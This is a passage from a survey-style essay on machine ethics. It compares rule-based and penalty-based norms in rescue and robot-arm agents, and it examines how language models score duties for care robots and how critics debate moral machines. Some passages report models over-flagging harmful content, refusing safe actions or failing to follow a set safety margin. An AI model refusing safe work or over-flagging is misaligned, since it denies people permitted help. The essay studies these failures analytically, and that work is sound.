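The paper attributes the dutiful agent's lead to its respect for commitments. However, the dutiful agent is also the only one that checks what a detour will lead to after the pickup, so foresight may explain its lead.

The utilitarian agents are even more short-sighted than the John example suggests. Everyone in the experiment has the same deadline, so if the agent reaches Sheila in time, everyone else who is waiting is still alive. Because the agent applies its formula at that moment, the 100-point penalty for a death can never count against a detour.

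The totals also suggest that foresight explains much of the difference in results. The dutiful agent rescued more people overall, so the utilitarian-deontic agent was failing by its own standard. If the dutiful agent had been sacrificing good outcomes to keep its word, one would expect it to have rescued fewer.

The dutiful agent's limit of one extra rescue may have helped too, because it always leaves a seat for John, whether or not the agent checks his deadline. The utilitarian-deontic agent can pick up two strangers on the way and reach John with a full vehicle.

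To separate these explanations, one could build a far-sighted version of the utilitarian-deontic agent. It would score each plan at the end of the mission and count John's life the same as anyone else's. The technique exists, since the planner that Kolker and colleagues tested on the case of the stolen insulin judges whole plans by the states in which they can end. The experimenters would then need maps on which foresight and commitment recommend different things. With the distances used above, moving Max is enough. In the table, he waits either three moves beyond John or one move beyond Sheila, and the scores leave out time:

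| Where Max waits | Score for fetching John first | Score for fetching Sheila first | Far-sighted agent saves | Dutiful agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near John | 200 − 100 = 100 | 100 − 200 = −100 | John and Max | John and Max |
| Near Sheila | 100 − 200 = −100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | Sheila and Max | John |

An agent with no loyalty to John does exactly what the dutiful agent does on the first map, so only the second map shows whether an agent is keeping a commitment. The experimenters could also assign a different person without changing anything else on the map. This should often change whom the dutiful agent saves, but it should not affect whom the far-sighted agent saves, except in ties. If both agents had the same limit on extra rescues and the far-sighted agent matched the figure of 1.540 on the random maps, foresight would explain how many people the dutiful agent saves, and the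 commitment would explain only whom it saves.

On the second map, the dutiful agent lets two people die in order to save one, and it would do the same if the detour could save more. Ross thought that a promise should be kept over a slightly better alternative but not a much better one, whereas the dutiful agent keeps its commitment however much better the alternative is. It also lacks the release that Tang and colleagues include in their definition. The user who assigned John is the creditor, so an agent could radio the user to ask whether to go for Sheila and Max instead, but none of the five agents can do this.

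### Duties as limits and duties as prices

The deontic agents treat the hazard norm as a limit, while the utilitarian agent lets enough benefit outweigh a hazard. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches more directly by changing only how one planner handles illegal actions.

Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of three by three cells, from one cell to the opposite one. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. The robot sees the scene through a camera, and a learned model predicts where each push will leave the cube. The planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and a set of ranked legal rules determines which pushes would be illegal. There are three agents:

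- The "realistic" agent ignores the law and picks the plan that ends closest to the goal.
- The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will be illegal.
- The "deviant" agent keeps illegal pushes but adds 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, to a plan's final distance for each one.

If a plan with one illegal push ends 10 centimetres closer to the goal than the best legal plan, the deviant agent takes it. If it needs two illegal pushes, the price is 13.4 centimetres and the agent stays legal. Each agent did 400 runs:

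| Agent | Cube reached the goal | Robot kept the rule about the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Treating the rule as a limit produced more compliance than treating it as a penalty, but fewer finished tasks. The social agent discarded every push it expected to be illegal, yet it broke the rule in about a third of its runs. Its predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, so some pushes that looked legal sent the cube into the centre. An illegal crossing could then turn the sign red, which obliged the robot to stop, and the social agent obeyed. Much of its lost success therefore came from stopping after violations it had not foreseen.

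Waldner and colleagues scored two agents on all the rules. One that had the cube's true position complied with the law in 93 per cent of runs, and the social agent complied in 64.7 per cent. When the social agent planned with a 4-centimetre margin around the cube, it complied in 88.7 per cent of runs and finished more tasks. These results are a reason for caution about the rescue agents' perfect record on hazards, because those agents always have accurate information about which cells are hazardous and where a move will take them, which a real vehicle in smoke would lack.

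The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. In the figures above, the rule is broken if any part of the cube crosses the centre cell. If it is broken only when the cube's midpoint crosses that cell, the social agent kept the rule in 94.8 per cent of the same runs.

A penalty can work better than a limit. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests learning agents on variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by harming fewer. It ranks the norms and gives each a weight so large that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. In one task, a trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can let it run, divert it so that it kills three, or push one bystander into its path. When the norm against pushing ranked first, an agent that subtracted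 the weighted violations from its reward scored 0.931 out of 1, compared with 0.704 for an agent that had to keep its violations below a limit and 0.413 for one trained on the task reward alone. The agent with the penalty came first in all 14 reported comparisons. Whether a penalty works probably depends on its size. A penalty of half a cell is small for a robot that has to cross the whole grid, whereas a weight of 200 makes the top norm almost a strict priority.

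Strict priority also causes problems when an agent can't be sure of avoiding a violation. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that such an agent may ignore its lower norms and its own task, because almost anything it does slightly raises the risk of breaking the top norm. If fire could spread to any cell, a rescue agent that ranked avoiding hazards first might never leave the haven. Their method lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. In the rescue task, this would let the agent accept a small risk of entering a hazard cell to reach John, but not drive through fire to save a few seconds.

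Other designers keep the limit but apply it to the whole plan. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing three jobs sooner: reminding someone to take medicine, helping them shower and making breakfast. The quickest order may be wrong, because on most days breakfast should follow the shower, and the medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days. Their method looks for the most rewarding behaviour that satisfies a constraint, such as a minimum probability of reaching some result. A designer could therefore require the rescue agent to reach John with a probability of at least 0.9 and let it choose whom to help within that limit. The method finds a solution that no small change would improve, though not necessarily the best one. It does not yet handle conflicting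 norms, so for John in the burning building, someone would still have to decide whether the promise or the prohibition gives way.

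## Using language models to recognise and weigh duties

Someone deciding whether an agent should break a prohibition to reach John could describe the case to a language model in two sentences and ask what the agent should do. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from a huge quantity of text and answer questions in ordinary words. In a care robot, such a model could do up to three jobs: turn what the patient says into perceptions, score each action against each duty, or simply name the action to take.

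### Reading what the patient says

A patient may say that he will take the pill after lunch, that his doctor told him to stop, or that the pill is poison. The eldercare robot records all three as the same refusal, but a language model can distinguish them even if no designer foresaw them. It could also assess from the conversation whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and estimate the illness severity and mental state that Dyoub and Lisi's rules need.

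There is some evidence that language models can identify the morally relevant features of a situation. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), participants compared answers by models and by people to questions about 12 short moral stories. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek Chat did significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features. But several models did worse than people in a second experiment, which was closer to the conditions in a day room with the television on because the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details.

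If the language model only supplies perceptions, the robot keeps its matrices and clauses, so its decisions remain almost as easy to audit. The danger is that the model will supply a perception that is plausible but wrong. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns users' free text into entries for a rule engine. The engine enforces its rules on every entry, but it cannot reject a wrong entry that has the right form. The entry "Refused medication: true" has the right form even if the patient only wanted a glass of water first. The robot could catch many such errors by asking "So you don't want to take it today?" before it warns him.

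### Scoring the actions

A language model could also replace the decision tree that fills in the robot's matrices. Unlike the tree, the model could use the name of the medicine, the patient's notes and a definition of each duty. If the patient refused a vitamin tablet, the model could score every action 0 for harm, and the existing clauses would make the robot leave him alone. If he refused a heart drug, the model could score leaving him alone −2 for harm, and the clauses would make the robot warn him.

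In exchange, the designer gives up the fixed table. An auditor can print every degree that the tree produces, but a model's scores may depend on any word in its instructions, so no complete list exists. Details that should not matter can also affect the scores. *Encoding Inequity* (2025) prompted language models to describe robot caregiving for people of different backgrounds. The descriptions were simpler when the prompt mentioned disability or age, and less positive in tone when it mentioned disability or an LGBTQ+ identity. The tree's output can't vary with these details because it has no perception for them. A designer could remove them from the model's input, but a patient's age may be a good reason to worry about a missed dose.

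### Learning priorities from examples

GenEth learns from an ethicist's verdicts. A care home might hope to teach a language model the same way, by showing it a few dozen of its nurses' decisions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models infer the value behind such decisions or only a surface preference that happens to accompany it.

They took six of Ross's duties, leaving out gratitude, and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes broad goals that guide people's behaviour across cultures. The five are security, conformity, tradition, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence (concern for people close to you). They paired these with superficial preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address. In one item, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts:

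| | One tool | The other tool |
|---|---|---|
| In the examples, the user always picks the first | Avoids harming people and adapts to the user | Corrects its past errors and always works the same way |
| In the test question | Avoids harming people and always works the same way | Corrects its past errors and adapts to the user |

The examples fit two explanations equally well. The user may hold a value, concern about harm, or only a surface preference for adaptable software. The test question distinguishes them because a model that has inferred the value predicts the first tool, while one that has inferred the surface preference predicts the second.

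Ashkinaze and colleagues put 12,000 such questions to each of nine models: two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1 and two of Llama 3. The models' answers matched the deeper value in 30 per cent of trials, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five comparisons within a family, and the average gap was 7 percentage points. Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent.

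These results are only limited evidence against the models. When both explanations fit perfectly, preferring the surface one is not a logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not give people the same task, so we don't know whether people would score higher. They also acknowledge that pairing a value perfectly with a surface feature is a worst case. But real examples contain accidental pairings too. If the patients whose refusals the nurses accept happen to be the polite ones, a model may learn to judge refusals by their politeness.

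The benchmark is weak evidence against using a model to score actions. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values were at stake and asked them to match options to values, the models were highly accurate. They had trouble inferring an unstated value, which they would not need to do if the designer supplied the list of duties. All nine models tested are now old, and no rerun on newer models appears to have been published, so the 30 per cent figure is a 2025 baseline that may not describe the models a designer would use today.

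### Letting the model decide

The simplest design is to describe the refusal to a language model and ask what the robot should do. The model can then suggest something outside the robot's six actions, such as asking the patient why he doesn't want the pill. It can also give a fluent reason for whatever it suggests.

People often object that a model may answer the same question differently each time. The variation comes mainly from a random draw among likely next words, so a designer can reduce it by having the program always take the most likely one. Getting the same answer when only the wording changes is harder. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, which gives 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels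 of severity, with the two wrongs presented in both orders, making 60 sets of choices across the five models.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted some ranking of the seven principles. The model followed a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least serious. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, but its results stayed the same after the swap at only three of the six levels.

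Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the model's separate sets. A designer who checks only a model's average agreement with people would miss the problem.

The study measures the probability of the first word of each answer. This required turning off the models' reasoning before answering, which might well help, and leaving out Claude, for which those probabilities aren't available. The eldercare robot's choice can also depend on the order in which it compares actions, but a program can find every case where this happens, whereas nobody can search every way of describing a refusal.

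Legitimate context can also change a model's answer. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models chose options that favoured autonomy or beneficence more often when an individual or a medical team had the final say, and leaned towards justice when a committee did. That may be sensible, because committees often have to share out scarce resources. A care home would still want to know whether the weight its robot gives to a patient's wishes depends on who is in charge according to its instructions.

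### Household robots that won't change their priorities

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests how models choose actions for a robot. It contains 8,707 household scenes, each with a generated image, a task and several reasonable actions that serve different values. In one, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, so the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. Ten models that accept both images and text, of a kind roboticists use for planning, chose what the robot should do.

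Left to themselves, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they seldom chose the action that protected privacy, a value that every group in Zhong and Schmiedel's study had raised. A care home could try to correct this by instructing the robot to put privacy first, so Han and colleagues tested such instructions:

| Instruction | Correct choices across the ten models |
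|---|---|
| Favours the value the model would have chosen anyway | 65–80% |
| Favours a different value | 13–25% |
| Random guessing, when the instruction favours a different value | About 20% |

Failure to understand the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly name the value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction in only 16 to 29 per cent of cases. Further training worked much better than instructions. After training on the scenes, one small model's success with conflicting instructions rose from 18 to 78 per cent.

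Most of the ten models are small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. The "correct" answers also came from language models, which predicted how each person in the scene would react and then labelled the actions accordingly. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that writing "respect the patient's wishes" into a robot's instructions will make it do so. Other tests of care robots are easier. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses 270 harmful instructions that a robot should refuse, whereas every option in the medicine case has something in its favour.

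### When a developer's own principles conflict

Companies that build language models write long specifications of how the models should behave. These specifications contain several duties but no complete method for weighing them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where this causes problems. They generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how far each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6.

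At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three models from different companies as judges. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or unclear.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | All five models fail |
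|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give quite different answers and all of them fail, the specification may be at fault. One clause requires the model to assume that users mean well, and others require it to avoid enabling harm. When a risky request could be honest research, the model breaches a principle whether it helps or refuses. Ross's critics raise a similar problem about his duties, which can also conflict.

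The judges didn't agree on what the specification meant either. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time. One response was a plan for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as a parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 rated it compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because it left out established science.

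Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to provoke conflict, so the totals don't show how often ordinary users encounter one, and newer models have replaced the twelve they tested. But the problem of interpretation persists in newer models. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed definitions for labelling harmful content, and 191 disagreements remained on one collection of chats. Telling the models how cautious to be did not resolve these disagreements, because the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" caution differently. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with Opus, the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had flagged too much, typically by reacting to an alarming word and ignoring the exceptions in the definition. A robot running a small model on board could react to the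 word "pain" in the same way.

### The model proposes degrees and a principle decides

A designer can use a language model's knowledge of medicines and people without letting the model decide between conflicting duties. The model receives a written description of the situation and a definition of each degree, like those in MedEthEx's table, and proposes the 42 degrees for the robot's six actions. The ten clauses then rank the actions as before. Each refusal leaves a record that a nurse can read and correct, and the same degrees always lead to the same choice.

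The published numbers show how accurate the model would have to be. In the matrix for the refused medicine, there are 83 ways to get a single degree wrong by one step. (Each of the 42 degrees can be too high or too low, except that notifying already has the lowest possible degree for autonomy.) Applying the clauses to each altered matrix leaves warning the patient as the one best action in 67 of them. In the other 16, the robot chooses differently or has no clear choice. Four of these show what can happen:

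| Degree that the model gets wrong | Correct | Proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify: minimise harm | 1 | 2 | The robot notifies the nurse without warning the patient |
| Notify: respect autonomy | −2 | −1 | Warning and notifying tie |
| Seek task: maximise good | 1 | 2 | No verdict between warning the patient and leaving him |
| Seek task: prevent immobility | 0 | 1 | The robot leaves the patient and looks for another task |

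The last mistake is easy to make, because a robot that looks for a task might find somebody who has been sitting still too long. About one in five small errors matters, and a program can identify in advance which degrees a person should confirm.

How the designer asks for the degrees also affects their quality. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models directly for numbers often gave unreliable and inconsistent scores, so they had a model first describe what an answer at each level would look like and then match the real answers to those descriptions. Han and colleagues replaced five-point ratings with yes-or-no questions when checking their data, because the judging model awarded 4 or 5 in more than 85 per cent of cases. *MedConstBench* (2026) has a panel of models score answers to medical dilemmas. It splits each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles into three narrower criteria,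 each scored from 0 to 2. These examples suggest asking the model narrow questions, much as MedEthEx's interface does with health care workers, and computing the degrees from its replies.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact design on a care robot, and the evidence from similar systems is thin. In Zhong and colleagues' *Principles2Plan*, a user rates the importance of each ethical feature in the model's draft rules from 1 to 5, and the system turns the rules into costs for an ordinary planner. In an evaluation of the underlying method, the model produced working code 82.2 per cent of the time, though working code can still express a bad rule. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), a trained language classifier estimates how risky a robot's task is and thresholds determine whether the robot proceeds, but a single risk score can't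 show which duty is at stake.

A logic solver can catch some of a language model's mistakes. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracted moral dilemmas from old books and wrote each one as a premise and two duties in formal logic. A solver then checked whether the agent could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The solver would also pass a logically consistent dilemma that misrepresented the book, so a reader is still needed to catch such errors.

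### Are explicit rules still worth writing?

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, make the fullest recent case for explicit rules. They argue that when one neural network handles both the goal and the ethics, nobody can see the reasons for a decision, challenge a particular rule or verify the ethical part separately. Their design, GRACE, uses Horty's default rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A language model chooses among these, and a guard blocks any others.

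The worked example for GRACE is an AI therapist. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The only rule that applies protects private information such as his location, so the system does nothing. A human adviser objects, and the system adds a rule that it should report foreseeable harm, ranked above privacy. Then the patient writes the same message and adds a request not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with an older one about following a patient's wishes. Neither outranks the other, so GRACE leaves the choice to the language model.

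This is the same problem as the refused medicine, with higher stakes, and the explicit rules reproduce the conflict they were supposed to settle. An adviser could rank the two rules, but only after somebody had noticed the gap. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full design.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues that if a language model can't reliably keep a robot a set distance from people, nobody should trust it with vaguer safety goals. A conventional controller either permits an action or blocks it, whereas a model may refuse safe actions or carry out others with too little safety margin.

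According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its first constitution for Claude consisted of short, precise rules, but in the current one Anthropic favours good judgement over rigid rules and gives arguments for everything it asks of Claude. The argument for this approach is that rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and a general-purpose assistant meets such situations constantly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites an experiment that partly supports this argument. A model trained on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity behaved quite well, although more specific principles gave the developers better control over particular behaviours.

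Jahn and colleagues concede that fixed rules cope badly with context, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of machine to consider. The care robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre, has nine written rules that staff could learn in a morning. A general-purpose assistant would need a list of rules that nobody knows how to complete. For a robot with six actions, the stronger case is for using the language model to understand the patient and leaving the decision to written rules that a nurse can have someone change.

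## Handling conflicts that have no agreed answer

Written rules sometimes give no verdict, as with GRACE's therapy patient or a tie under the eldercare robot's principle. To repair such a gap, a designer has to know what caused it, and there are four common causes.

Sometimes the robot lacks a fact. A resident refuses his evening tablet, and the robot has no record of whether the day staff have already given it to him. Everyone agrees on what to do in either case, so the robot should check the chart or ask. If it can't find out in time, it should choose the action that does less damage if its guess is wrong. For most medicines that means waiting, because a late dose is easier to put right than a double one.

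Sometimes the facts are clear, but no ethicist judged a similar case when the program learned its principle. Suppose a resident falls, bruises his hip and asks the robot not to tell anyone. If all the training cases were about refused medicine, the principle's clauses don't cover secrets, although most nurses would want to know about the fall. Ethicists can fix this by judging the new case and having the program learn from it.

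People judging the same case can disagree even when they have all the facts. Suppose a resident who understands what alcohol is doing to his liver asks a robot for another whisky. Some people would respect his choice, and others would protect his health. More facts or training cases won't resolve this disagreement, so someone has to decide whose judgement the robot will follow.

In a true dilemma, every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a care home has promised Ana and Ben that its robot will come at once if they fall. They fall in the same minute, at opposite ends of the building, and are equally hurt. The judges may all agree that the robot can go to either of them, but the care home will still break its promise to the other. A better principle would not prevent this. The robot should go to one of them immediately, call someone for the other, and make amends afterwards.

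A tie in the program's output may come from any of these causes. To tell them apart, a designer can give several judges the same full description and see whether their verdicts converge. Anderson and Anderson maintain that GenEth helps because it reveals whether ethicists differ over which features are relevant, the degrees of those features, or their relative weight. A doctor's medical knowledge may settle a dispute about how harmful a missed dose is, but it can't settle how much harm justifies overriding a patient.

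### The rule against deciding without consensus

Anderson and Anderson reject the view that all value judgements are relative to a society or an individual. They hold that ethicists agree about the right action in many particular cases, and they expect agreement in the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work. They also think it is easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They say machines should not make decisions in areas where ethicists disagree.

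Their optimism has some support, since five ethicists mostly agreed with GenEth's verdicts in the Andersons' test. But ethicists don't live with the robot, and in the nursing home Zhong and Schmiedel studied, even residents and staff disagreed over how to treat a refusal.

The Andersons have stated their rule in two ways, with different consequences. In the article on GenEth, it applies to individual decisions. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), where eight researchers each answer the same critics, the Andersons apply it to whole domains. A machine should not work autonomously in any domain where it might face a question on which ethicists have no consensus.

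A robot already on duty can't follow a rule to wait for ethicists to agree before it decides. If it does nothing about the whisky in the meantime, the resident gets no whisky, which is the outcome one side wanted. The eldercare robot also scores waiting in its matrix, as it does any other action. Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, points out that machines that freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation would not really be autonomous, and that few people would want one. A robot that has frozen also can't help the next resident who falls.

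The version that keeps robots out of domains with disputed cases can be followed, because people apply it before the robot starts work. But taken strictly, it would bar robots from every care home, since disputed cases will eventually arise in any home. The Andersons can't mean this, because they are developing an eldercare robot. A more workable rule would be to give the robot tasks that seldom raise disputed questions and decide in advance what it will do when one arises.

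Erica Neely argues in the same article that machines can't wait for principles that everyone accepts as correct, because people don't wait for them either. They already face moral situations and have to act. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, make a similar point about self-driving cars, which have no time to consult anyone before a crash. These arguments show that a robot needs some way of acting without consensus, but not that it should act that way when it has time to consult people.

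### Asking a person

The Andersons recommend keeping people involved when the ethics of a decision is in dispute. A nurse can look at a resident, talk to him, and answer for the decision afterwards better than a robot can.

But asking takes time, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. If the night nurse usually answers within ten minutes, the delay hardly matters for the whisky, but it could be fatal for a resident with chest pain who says he doesn't want any fuss. A robot that hands over decisions therefore needs a default action for every kind of question it might ask, and the designer has to choose these defaults without the nurse's help.

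Asking the nurse about the whisky may also wrong the resident, because it reveals that he is drinking, which he may have wanted to keep private. Leaving out his name won't help much if the nurse can see which room the robot is in. A better solution is to ask him when he moves in, while he is sober and well, whom the robot may consult and about what.

The nurse's answer doesn't end the disagreement either. If the nurses have different views on alcohol, whether the resident gets his whisky depends on who is on shift. The home can reduce this problem by agreeing on a policy, but that policy will still be one side's view or a compromise.

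Formosa and Ryan would let a machine make a moral judgement when handing it to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. "Too inefficient" is dangerously flexible, because an understaffed care home could apply it to almost any question. Robots would then decide most often in the homes with the fewest people to notice their mistakes.

### The fourth glass of wine

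In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object more generally to machines that make moral judgements. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. They examine the reasons researchers have given for building one and find none of them good enough.

One reason given for building moral robots is that they could refuse to let people misuse them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with the example of an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot fetches it, the person could be misusing the robot to damage their own health, or the robot could just be doing its job. They argue that anyone who wants a robot to judge such requests must have a very clear way of distinguishing a good robot from a bad one. They also argue that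 a machine's consistency benefits the public only if people already know the right answers. The lack of agreed answers is a bigger problem for a product than for a nurse, because a nurse with debatable views on wine affects only her own patients, who can argue with her, while a manufacturer could install the same view in thousands of homes.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, because they think designers can get the benefits of robots without giving them moral reasoning. For example, Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator and leaves the decision to her. Designers can make other machines safe and restrict where people use them.

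Several of their critics say what the robot should do about the wine:

| Reply | Answer | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The Andersons, in Poulsen and colleagues | If the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, contact her and don't bring the wine | The doctor may be watching for depression or a dangerous interaction with medicines |
| Poulsen, in the same article | Put wellbeing before pleasure | Some care values should always come first |
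| Neely, in the same article | A care robot should probably refuse, but a robot that only fetches things should bring it | What the robot is for, and what the person agreed to |
| Formosa and Ryan | Usually bring it | People don't normally override others' choices to improve their health |

Defenders of moral machines disagree about the wine example, which is awkward for them, but many of their differences come from facts that the example leaves out. Neely would reconsider her answer if the person were in palliative care, where comfort matters more than long-term health. Formosa and Ryan's answer depends on how drunk the person already is. The defenders still disagree about a competent adult who knows the risks and has not agreed to any supervision. Poulsen's ranking counts against bringing the wine, while Formosa and Ryan would presume in favour of it.

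The defenders' best point is that a robot without moral reasoning still settles the conflict one way or the other. It may always bring the wine, or always stop after three glasses, and either way it can't make an exception for someone who is dying. Formosa and Ryan say the same about another of the critics' examples, a car that won't start when its driver has been drinking. The car also wouldn't start for a woman who had been drinking and needed to escape a violent partner, and it couldn't take her reasons into account.

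Making the robot safe doesn't remove the problem. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa imagines a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement, and who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is safe, but it ignores a decision that is hers to make. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that a person should be doing this job. That is persuasive for feeding, but less so for fetching things at three in the morning, when there may be nobody else to do it. Their critique is a good reason not to advertise a robot as ethical, but a weaker reason for leaving moral considerations out of a robot that will be in the home anyway.

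### Features that change sides

People who disagree about whether to bring the wine still agree that pleasure is a reason to bring it and harm is a reason not to. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view, known as particularism, is that the same feature can be a reason for an action in one case, a reason against it in another, and irrelevant in a third. Ross's prima facie duties, by contrast, always count in the same direction.

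The Andersons' programs depend on Ross's assumption. In GenEth, the duty to maximise or minimise a feature stays the same in every case. Its clauses set only lower bounds, so satisfying a duty to a higher degree can never make an action less preferable.

Keeping a resident company usually counts in favour of a robot staying with her, but on the day her brother dies she wants to be alone. If company is the robot's only duty, staying scores 1 and leaving scores −1 both on an ordinary day and on that day, although the right answers are opposite. Anderson and Anderson usually treat contradictory verdicts by looking for a missing feature, which here is respect for her wishes. On the day of her brother's death, staying scores −1 and leaving scores 1 for this feature. Company still counts in favour of staying, but her wishes outweigh it. This treatment also works as a reply to Dancy, though Anderson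 and Anderson don't present it as one.

Other cases are harder to explain in this way. Suppose the robot could amuse a resident with either of two jokes mocking his neighbour, who has dementia, and the resident would enjoy one more than the other. If pleasure always counted in favour of an action, and both jokes humiliated the neighbour equally, the more enjoyable joke would be the better one to tell. Many people would think it no better, or even worse. To keep Ross's assumption, the designer has to replace pleasure with two features, innocent pleasure and pleasure in someone's humiliation, and tell the robot to minimise the second.

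This reply is always available, because any two cases differ in some way. No pair of verdicts could count against it, so it is poor evidence that morality really consists of fixed duties. Adding a duty may also mean that the robot needs more perceptions, and ethicists have to judge more cases to show how the new duty compares with the others. The new features may be harder to detect. A microphone can pick up laughter, but distinguishing innocent from cruel laughter takes some of the moral judgement that the principle was supposed to replace.

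A designer who agreed with Dancy might have a machine judge each case as a whole. Anderson and Anderson mention an experiment of this kind by Marcello Guarini, who used a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, but the network doesn't produce a reason that a patient could question. For a robot with six actions in one building, it is probably better to keep the duties and add a feature whenever an existing one favours an action in one case and counts against it in another. Dancy's objection is most serious when a home buys a robot that learned its principle somewhere else, because a feature that counted in favour of an action in the old setting may count against it in the new one.

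### Whose judgement counts

Public opinion about these cases depends partly on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses. One case described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. More than three quarters of respondents said that if the patient owned the robot, it should obey requests for a drink at least some of the time. Fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient who owned the robot changed to "never" for one who didn't. But when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, opinion was evenly divided.

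Readers of a robotics website are not a representative sample. Ownership is also a poor basis for the decision, because the drink does Emma the same harm whoever paid for the robot. Ownership may matter indirectly, since someone who accepts a robot from a hospital might also be accepting the hospital's rules. In that case, the home should ask what she agreed to.

Another option is to let the user decide. Vanderelst and Willems, in *Survey*, asked people how a care robot should handle private health information, and suggested that if the answers varied widely, users might need to adjust their robots before deployment. *Machine Ethics in Care* examines the idea of making the robot a "moral avatar" that acts on its user's moral outlook. This is attractive when nobody else is affected. However, Emma may ask the robot in the morning to help her stop drinking and order it in the evening to bring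 her gin, and an avatar would have to determine which request reflects her values. In a shared home, it would also leave out the neighbours' moral views.

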